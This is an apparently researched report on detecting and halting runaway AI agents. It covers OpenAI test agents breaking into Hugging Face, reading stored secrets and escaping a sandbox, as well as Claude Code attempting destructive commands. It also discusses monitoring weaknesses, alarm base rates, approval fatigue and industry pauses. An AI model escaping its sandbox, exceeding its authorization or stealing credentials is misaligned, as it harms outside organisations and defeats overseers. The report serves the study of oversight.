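| 8 July | Agents in new tests reached the internet and set up another message board | Nobody at OpenAI raised an alarm |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face | Nobody yet |
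| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recorded action against Hugging Face took place, after it cut network access | Hugging Face's security team |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing its source | The public |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI began stopping the tests | OpenAI's security staff |
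| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |

About 58 hours, most of them over a weekend, passed between the first loss of Hugging Face's data and the last recorded action. According to noze, several of the company's security tools produced warnings, but nobody raised their priority or connected them during the attack. An AI-based system for sorting alerts eventually connected them. According to OpenAI, the agents went from one compromised machine to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, so a warning read on Monday morning would have come too late to prevent that. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

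Hugging Face's defences may have contributed a little less to the halt than the order of events suggests. METR found that many agents from two separate batches stopped early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine, and Hugging Face's staff cut off the remaining activity.

To understand the attack, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines.

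OpenAI was slower to learn of its own role. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned separate activity by agents that had broken into OpenAI's own systems. While investigating that, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. This was nine days after the agents first took Hugging Face's data. OpenAI might have taken even longer if the agents had attacked only outsiders. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

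Failure to notice explains only part of the delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Staff investigated on 27 June and decided that they did not need to stop the test. After investigating again on 5 July, they repaired the service, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July.

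Even after the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. During that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of OpenAI's security monitoring tools. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models mainly responsible, but they found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

Most of what is known about OpenAI's detection and response comes from OpenAI. METR's investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation. Hugging Face's account independently supports the dates of the attack and of its disclosure.

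### Other incidents that surfaced late

Another incident, on 18 June 2026, involved an AI agent and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's developer learned of it in August, at least six weeks later, and the Australian government was informed on 10 September, twelve weeks after the incident. For between 10 and 40 days, only the developer knew, so the government could not investigate or protect itself.

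On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organizations' systems during evaluations dating back to April, at least three months earlier. Staff may have known before the disclosure, since a company may need time to establish what happened before making it public. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also acknowledged similar behaviour by its models. The publicity around that attack may have prompted other companies to review their old tests.

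These cases can't show how long it typically takes to notice a runaway agent, because agents caught within a minute rarely make the news and agents that nobody catches never do.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty trading program on 1 August 2012. The program contained no AI model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, described what happened that morning in an order published in October 2013.

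Knight had meant to install new code on all eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server ran old code that no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error. Trading did not open until 9:30, so staff still had time to prevent the accident. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

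Over about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. New orders then activated the old code on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

The final loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute of trading. Knight was in a much better position to notice than OpenAI, because the program belonged to Knight, ran on its servers, and was losing its money. Knight still took 45 minutes to stop it. When operators know that something is wrong but not which part, they may do better to halt everything first and then look for the fault.

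### People as monitors

One response is to have a person watch the agent. Psychologists have studied such tasks since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals. His participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in equal steps, and had to press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. He reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) that they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

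People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for a target among other objects on a screen, as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. People who keep finding nothing give up on each image sooner.

People also defer to automated systems. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to flag a problem, these students missed it more often than students who had no computer. Some also followed the computer's advice when reliable instruments showed that it was wrong.

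None of these experiments involved an AI agent, and reading a transcript is more varied work than watching a dial. But the owner of a mostly reliable agent has a similar job. After approving 300 harmless commands, the owner is likely to give the next one less attention than the first.

Organizations may overrate their ability to notice a runaway agent. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a WanAware survey of IT leaders. Nine in ten were confident of finding rogue agents, but just 26% expected to be able to work out within minutes what such an agent had affected. WanAware sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in the second figure being low. Both figures are IT leaders' opinions of their own readiness, not test results.

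### Automatic alarms

Software can watch every agent without fatigue. Dhodapkar and Pishori's SafetyDrift is designed to raise an alarm before harm occurs. After each step, it records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool the agent has used, and whether the agent's actions can be undone. It then applies fixed rules to this record to assign one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated".

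The researchers then estimated how often agents move between levels, using a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next level depends only on the current one. If P is the table of these chances, multiplying h copies of P together gives the table for h steps ahead, written Pʰ. So the monitor can look up the chance of a violation within, say, five steps and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every level.

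Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs in which a Claude Sonnet agent worked on simulated office and technical tasks. They set aside 72 runs for testing, 38 of which contained a violation. The monitor flagged 36 of those 38 (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before the violation. It also flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately flagged 53% of the violating runs and 38% of the safe ones.

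SafetyDrift's results may depend more on the type of task than on what the agent did. Across the 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs, 80 of the 100 data-handling runs and 6 of the 157 technical runs. A monitor that ignored the agent's behaviour and flagged every communication and data-handling run at the first step would catch 180 of the 186 runs with violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), which is about as good as SafetyDrift. The published figures therefore don't show that SafetyDrift can tell a harmful email task from a harmless one, as the operator of an email agent would need it to do.

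The labels are also rough. Dhodapkar and Pishori's rules can count a run as a violation if the agent handled sensitive data and then sent an email, even if it had properly removed the sensitive parts. Both researchers acknowledge this and say the method still needs testing outside simulations.

Another approach is to monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI has expanded this monitoring since July and says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident in detail, and its report doesn't give the system's false-alarm rate. The method also depends on the reasoning being readable. Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, a company that evaluates AI safety, told IT Brew that such monitoring is getting harder and that the monitors can be attacked.

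### How many alarms would be false

More than half of SafetyDrift's test runs contained a violation. In ordinary use the share would presumably be far lower, which changes what an alarm means. Let b be the base rate, the share of runs that contain a violation. Let d be the share of those runs that the monitor flags, and f the share of safe runs that it flags by mistake. The chance that an alarm is real is then

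d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and its monitor performs as SafetyDrift did in the test. The first base rate below comes from that test, and the others are assumptions.

| Share of runs with a violation | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 5,000 | 560 | 90% |
| 10% | 947 | 1,062 | 47% |
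| 1% | 95 | 1,168 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,179 | 0.8% |

At a base rate of one in a thousand, the monitor still flags nine of the day's ten violations, but staff have to find them among almost 1,200 alarms. At five minutes an alarm, that is 99 hours of work a day, or a dozen people on eight-hour shifts. Violations would be rarer among these alarms than the targets were in Wolfe's study, where participants missed 30% of them. If staff also missed 30% of the flagged violations, the company would catch between six and seven of the ten.

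The number of false alarms is uncertain because the test included only 34 safe runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori's 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is 5% to 27%, which would mean about 500 to 2,700 false alarms a day.

For half of the alarms to be real at this base rate, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one safe run in a thousand. To show that it is this accurate, the company would need to test it on about 3,000 safe runs without a single false alarm. The company could also pass each alarm to a second, slower check before it reaches a person. If that check wrongly confirmed only 1% of the false alarms, staff would see about 12 false alarms a day instead of 1,179. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second monitor that also flags every email containing customer data would remove very few of the false alarms.

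The time staff spend on false alarms affects how strict the response rules can be. Under OpenAI's new rules, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If a rule like this had applied to the alert on 19 July, and staff had received the page promptly, they would have paused the agents by about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But spending the full half hour on each of 1,179 false alarms a day would take nearly 600 hours of work daily. OpenAI keeps the workload manageable by paging people only for the most severe alerts. A less severe alert could still turn out to matter, as the emails at Knight Capital did.

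## Why users leave agents running

An alarm leaves somebody with a decision, because stopping an agent costs something and the agent may be doing nothing wrong. A simple rule, also made for this discussion, is to stop the agent when

p × H > C

Here p is the chance that something is wrong, H is the further harm the agent would do in that case if left running, and C is the loss from stopping it.

Suppose an agent is moving a company's customers to a new billing system when a monitor raises an alarm. Such alarms are right one time in ten. If this one is right, the agent is exposing customers' bank details and will do another $100,000 of harm unless it is stopped. Stopping it would cost $5,000 in staff time and repeated work. The expected harm from letting it run is 0.1 × $100,000 = $10,000, so stopping it is better for society. But most of the harm would fall on the customers. If the company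 bears only a fifth of it, the company's expected loss is $2,000. That is less than the cost of stopping the agent, so a company that considers only its own money lets it run.

Operators can also go wrong by looking only a few minutes ahead. If the $100,000 of harm would build up evenly over ten hours, the expected harm in the next ten minutes is about $167. That is far less than the $5,000 cost of stopping the agent, so the operator waits, then makes the same choice ten minutes later. Over sixty such waits, the expected harm adds up to the full $10,000. Waiting makes sense only if the operator will learn something in the meantime or can soon stop the agent more cheaply.

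Few operators do this calculation, but each pressure that keeps agents running affects one of its terms or the operator's beliefs about that term.

### Lost work

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, provides some direct evidence of what users lose when they stop an agent. A quarter reported losing progress when an agent's context unexpectedly reset, which has much the same effect as a badly timed stop. Most (83%) said agents reduced their workload, so stopping an agent means taking back some of that work. A business loses more if it no longer has anyone to do the job by hand.

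A careless halt can destroy a lot of valuable work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a cluster of servers). It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed unfinished training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check blocked the commands, but a person who halted everything in a panic could cause the damage that the check prevented.

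Lowering the cost of stopping helps even if the operator cares only about its own losses. If the billing agent saved its progress often enough to cut that cost from $5,000 to $1,500, the company would stop it to avoid its own expected loss of $2,000.

### Trust from easy trials

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Anthropic sees this as a gradual build-up of trust, but adds that some users may just have got around to changing the default setting, which asks for approval.

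Trust of this kind is reasonable if the trials resemble the job. If an agent sorts 100 test emails without a mistake, its owner can be fairly confident that it gets fewer than 3% of similar emails wrong. The trial is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a much larger inbox. Summer Yue's agent behaved well for weeks in a small test inbox, then began deleting email from her real one.

Good outcomes can also mislead people who are taking a real risk. A plane's approach is unstable if the plane is too fast, too high or otherwise not set up for landing as the airline requires. The crew should then normally abandon the landing, climb and try again. *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), a safety notice from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, warns that more crews are landing anyway. Its data for 2024 and 2025 indicate that continuing an unstable approach makes an adverse event,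 such as a hard landing, 80 to 100 times more likely. But many of these landings are uneventful, and the regulator says crews and airlines can misread that as evidence that the safety margin was acceptable.

If one stable approach in 10,000 ends badly and an unstable one is 100 times riskier, a pilot who continues ten unstable approaches still has about a 90% chance of ten good landings. An owner who leaves an agent unattended on ten nights could easily get the same false reassurance.

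### Effort already spent

Pilots rarely go around (abandon a landing and climb away), even when their approach is unstable. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around.

Danger to other people can't explain this, because the pilots are aboard too. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, Blajev and Curtis (2017) surveyed 2,340 pilots and a smaller number of airline managers to find the reasons. The pilots were not very aware of the risks of landing and did not find the official criteria realistic. The managers were mostly disengaged from the problem.

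Some of those 388 crews probably made the right choice. Pilots reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, and Blajev and Curtis conclude that crews should go around only when landing is the greater risk. This is the same stopping rule, applied to danger instead of money. But according to a study that Blajev and Curtis cite, going around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, in which planes leave the runway, over a 16-year period.

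Users may leave agents running partly because people dislike abandoning a task they have nearly finished. *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots* (Singh, 2025) reviews research on pilots who stick to a task after their priorities should have changed. In an older analysis that Blajev and Curtis cite, crews had pressed on despite warning signs in 42% of 76 accidents and serious incidents. The analysis covered only flights that went wrong, so it can't show how often pressing on ends well.

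Money already spent can have a similar effect. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked students to imagine running an aircraft company whose rival had just begun selling a better plane. If the company had already spent $9 million on its own version, 85% would spend the last $1 million to finish it, but only 17% would spend $1 million on such a plane if the company had spent nothing on it before.

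The stopping rule should include the value of finishing but not the money already spent. If an agent is ten hours into an eleven-hour job, stopping it may mean repeating ten hours of work, and that belongs in C. It is a mistake to keep the agent running when the result is no longer worth the remaining hour.

All of this evidence comes from pilots and students. Developers who use agents seem more willing to abandon a bad run. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 37% of them said they often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. Restarting a coding session is much easier and safer than aborting a landing in an airliner.

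### Tired approval

Each approval prompt gives the user a chance to stop the agent, and a user may see hundreds a day. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of them. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read a plan more closely than a single command.

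Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 testers hired by a research vendor. They knew it was a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, software that checks each action automatically, blocked 89% of the same commands.

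Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had a stake in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They had little to lose from a mistake, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting a real database.

A survey of 203 developers by Wu and other university researchers had similar results. In it, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote were almost as likely as the rest to say they did this for at least one kind of action (61% compared with 67%).

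Knowing about the danger didn't make developers more careful. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more. The sample wasn't representative and people reported their own habits, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of any sign that awareness helps.

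### Whether less approval means less oversight

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee the agent, because they interrupt it more often than new users do. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

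This is plausible, and if people catch so few dangerous commands at approval prompts, skipping the prompts may add little risk. But the figures show only that both rates rise with experience, so the people who approve everything automatically might not be the ones who interrupt. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway.

Users seem to interrupt agents more often to correct their work than to prevent danger. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a dangerous action is not among the five common reasons Anthropic lists. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 34% of developers cited a risky or destructive command as a reason for stepping in, while 65% said the agent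 had misunderstood the task.

Interrupting an agent also requires someone to be watching. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user can easily stay at the screen until it ends. In early 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people watch closely for that long. Even when someone is watching, a single command can do damage before they react.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that users who stop approving actions add other protections, such as tighter permissions. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use safeguards. Only 20% of the whole sample logged or audited what their agents did. Users can approve fewer actions and still oversee their agents well, but many seem to have given up approval without adding much other oversight.

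### Harm to other people

In the billing example, the company should stop the agent for society's sake if the chance of a problem exceeds 5%, which is $5,000 divided by $100,000. If the company considers only its own losses, the threshold rises as its share of the harm falls:

| Share of the harm the operator bears | Operator stops if the chance of a problem exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
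| 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 100% (never) |

Making the operator pay for all the damage would bring its threshold back to 5%, but only if victims can prove whose agent was responsible. An operator who owes $100,000 but gets caught one time in five has the same expected loss as one who bears a fifth of the harm.

This argument is standard economics, but there is less evidence of how it applies to agents. The closest evidence in Wu and colleagues' survey comes from 65 developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven kinds of action, they approved actions without close review more often than others did. Much of the harm from such failures would fall on patients, passengers or customers. But the survey didn't ask who would bear it, and these developers may have had other safeguards, so this is only weak evidence for the argument.

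### Doubt about who should act

The evidence on shared responsibility comes from cases where strangers needed help. In the escalator accident at Davis station, near Boston, about 12 people walked past the trapped man before someone called for help roughly 18 minutes later, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). Perez adds that two riders pulled at him briefly and then moved on. They had evidently seen that something was wrong, but they did not press the stop button.

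John Darley and Bibb Latané studied this kind of hesitation in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Participants heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Before the student's voice cut out, 85% of those who thought nobody else could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

Still, more people in a crowd can act. If each of five witnesses independently had a 31% chance of helping, at least one would help about 84% of the time (1 − 0.69⁵), almost the same as for a lone witness. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The Davis case was unusual, and other escalator accidents that became public in 2026 went better. In June, passers-by in nearby Cambridge pressed the emergency stop and the trapped person was unhurt,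 according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) describes another fall at Davis, where the person ahead pressed the button and the victim hurt a hand.

The comparison better fits an office where a dozen people see an agent posting strange messages in a shared channel and each assumes that its owner is dealing with it. It doesn't apply to someone running an agent alone at home. An agent's activity is much harder to interpret than the sight of a man caught in an escalator, so colleagues may hesitate for longer. The office can easily remove the doubt about who should act by naming one person responsible for each agent at any given hour.

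### Attachment to GPT-4o

Some people resist a shutdown because they are fond of the system. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested online. Some preferred GPT-4o's writing, and others described losing a friend or a partner. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back.

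OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice and despite further protests. The first protest had delayed the withdrawal by six months. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

GPT-4o's users are an imperfect guide to how people treat agents. They wanted to keep a conversational partner, while an agent's user usually wants a job finished and may not care which model does it. The withdrawal was also a product decision rather than an emergency halt. Some of these users might have accepted a shutdown if they had been told that GPT-4o was breaking into computers or deleting files.

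Even so, some users become attached to their agents. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur whose post Goldman quotes, named his agent Skippy. When the computer it ran on went offline for six hours, he "felt withdrawal", as if his best friend had disappeared. In the stopping rule, such attachment increases what the user loses by stopping the agent but doesn't change the danger to anyone else. One enthusiast's post can't show how common such attachment is.

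### Users who do stop agents, and halts that fire too often

Many users do intervene. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, and 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions. If experienced Claude Code users interrupt 9% of turns, one who goes through 50 turns in a day would stop the agent four or five times. These users are mostly developers at a keyboard, who can easily stop the agent and test the result. People who run agents overnight or in less familiar fields may behave differently.

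Stopping agents more often won't necessarily make them safer, because people switch off protections that annoy them. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. It also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic says tiredness with the prompts was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto to bypass the checks entirely.

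Ignoring an alarm can even be the right choice under the stopping rule. If only one run in a thousand contains a violation, about 0.8% of alarms from a monitor like SafetyDrift are real. With $100,000 at stake, the expected harm after an alarm is $800, less than the $5,000 cost of stopping the billing agent, so an operator who stopped at every alarm would lose money even if it bore all the harm. But a two-minute pause costing $50 would be worthwhile even for an operator who bore only a fifth of the harm, an expected loss of $160.

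Auto mode similarly reduces disruption by blocking a single action and letting the agent find another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Blajev and Curtis faced the same problem with go-arounds. They concluded that the existing guidance might call for go-arounds when the risk of landing was very low, and proposed new criteria for airlines to test. They also wanted airlines to install automatic alerts for unstable approaches if they could afford to, and thought these alerts might improve pilots' decisions more than any other single measure.

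## How competition affects the decision to halt

A company that stops its agents, or the training that produces them, may lose ground to a rival that carries on. This loss is part of C, the cost of stopping, but the company can't calculate it alone because the size of the loss depends on what the rival does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

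### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms are developing similar agents, and both see signs that the agents are getting out of control. Each must choose whether to halt or continue, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for each firm.

| | Firm B halts | Firm B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A halts** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
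| **Firm A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B halts, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by halting. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by halting. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both continue and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both halted.

Now suppose that a firm that continues faces a penalty of 2, perhaps because it has to pay damages or loses customers' trust. Continuing alone is then worth 2 and continuing alongside the rival is worth −1, so halting is the better choice whatever the rival does. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, but the firm has to expect to incur it. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of escaping a penalty of 2, the expected penalty is 0.8, and it continues.

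### What the game leaves out

The firms in this game choose only once, but real companies face similar choices every few months and can respond to each other. Suppose each firm halts as long as the other does, but continues in every later round once the other has failed to halt. A firm that continues first gets 4 once and 1 in each round after that, instead of 3 every time. If the firm values each round at a fraction d of the one before, halting every time is worth 3/(1 − d) and continuing is worth 4 + d/(1 − d), so halting is at least as good when d is 1/3 or more. A firm that expects to win the whole race in the current round cares little about later ones, so it has no reason to cooperate.

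The arrangement also requires each firm to know whether the other has stopped training, which outsiders can't easily tell when the training happens in a private data centre. If a firm can continue secretly for k rounds before its rival notices, it gets 4 each round, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 1/3. If d is 0.7, the arrangement can hold with a delay of three rounds but not four.

Finally, the firms may be unsure how dangerous their agents are, and their estimate of the danger can change the payoffs. Suppose both conclude that continuing alone is worth only 2, because it would create a danger that nobody would face if both halted. Each firm now does better by halting if its rival halts (3 against 2), but still does better by continuing if its rival continues (1 against 0), because the danger then exists anyway. A firm that thinks its rival will halt with probability q expects 3q from halting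 and 2q + (1 − q) from continuing, so it halts if q is above one half.

When two firms are both worried about a runaway agent, each will halt if it has good evidence that the other is halting, and no penalty is necessary. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If only one firm is worried, the other continues regardless, and the worried firm does better by continuing too.

### Anthropic's changed promise

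Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must add as its models become more capable. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it rolled back this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on.

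The old promise committed Anthropic to halting even if its rival continued, which is the worst result in the game for the firm that halts. The new policy avoids this, but if two firms are tied, neither has the lead that would make it pause.

OpenAI has a similar exception. Its safety framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to The Rundown AI. Such conditions would do more good if each company also promised to halt when its rivals do. Even then, two companies might not be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would require "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to agree.

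### What the companies halted in 2026

Despite these exceptions, both companies halted some of their work in the second half of 2026.

| Halt | What stopped | What continued | What prompted it | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Customer products, other research | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability | After |
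| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | The same | After the attack, but before any known harm by Astra |
| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk training | Followed break-ins by its models during tests | After |
| OpenAI, from late September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | An agent in training reached the internet | After a breach, with little reported harm |
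| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later versions | Poor results in internal safety tests | Before release |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next main model | Smaller-scale research | A decision to improve security and alignment first | Before |

OpenAI's first halt was broader at the start than the table suggests. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), right after the incident the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI kept working on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

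OpenAI says the new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, so safer training continues to use more computing after the pause ends.

OpenAI delayed Astra, its next model, because tests suggested that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the test finding, said the company had restarted the large run four days earlier under new security rules, and announced that Astra would be available soon. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

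Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that another agent got out of its sandbox on 20 September, despite the upgrades. The agent was supposed to search stored web pages offline but found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. An automatic stop that should have ended the run failed to trigger. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, staff halted the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

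OpenAI first stopped only that run, then extended the pause to all its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the fix and done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that the company also decided never to resume training the model involved.

A few days later, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) calls this one of the clearest recent cases of a company slowing down because it couldn't trust a model's behaviour. Cancelling the release kept the model from the public, but would not by itself have prevented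 an accident inside OpenAI.

Anthropic described its summer halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into outside organizations' systems. By contrast, no incident prompted its November delay. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

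According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of Anthropic's engineers had moved from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were moving. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

By the end of November, Anthropic's delay was the main halt still in force. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, referred to the company's September pause in the past tense but gave no end date. OpenAI had already released two more models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Zvi's *AI #196*.

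### How well the game fits

In the basic game neither firm halts, but these companies did, so the game doesn't describe them accurately. They may have halted partly because they already faced something like the charge of 2. After July, OpenAI had to expect that another attack on outsiders would reduce trust in the company and invite regulation. Most of the halts in the table followed an incident, which fits this explanation.

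Another reason is that the companies could halt part of their work for a few weeks, which would set them back much less than leaving the race. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but outsiders can't check how large it was. Earlier that month, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). If OpenAI could use some of the computers freed by the pause to serve customers, that would have made up for part of the lost training time.

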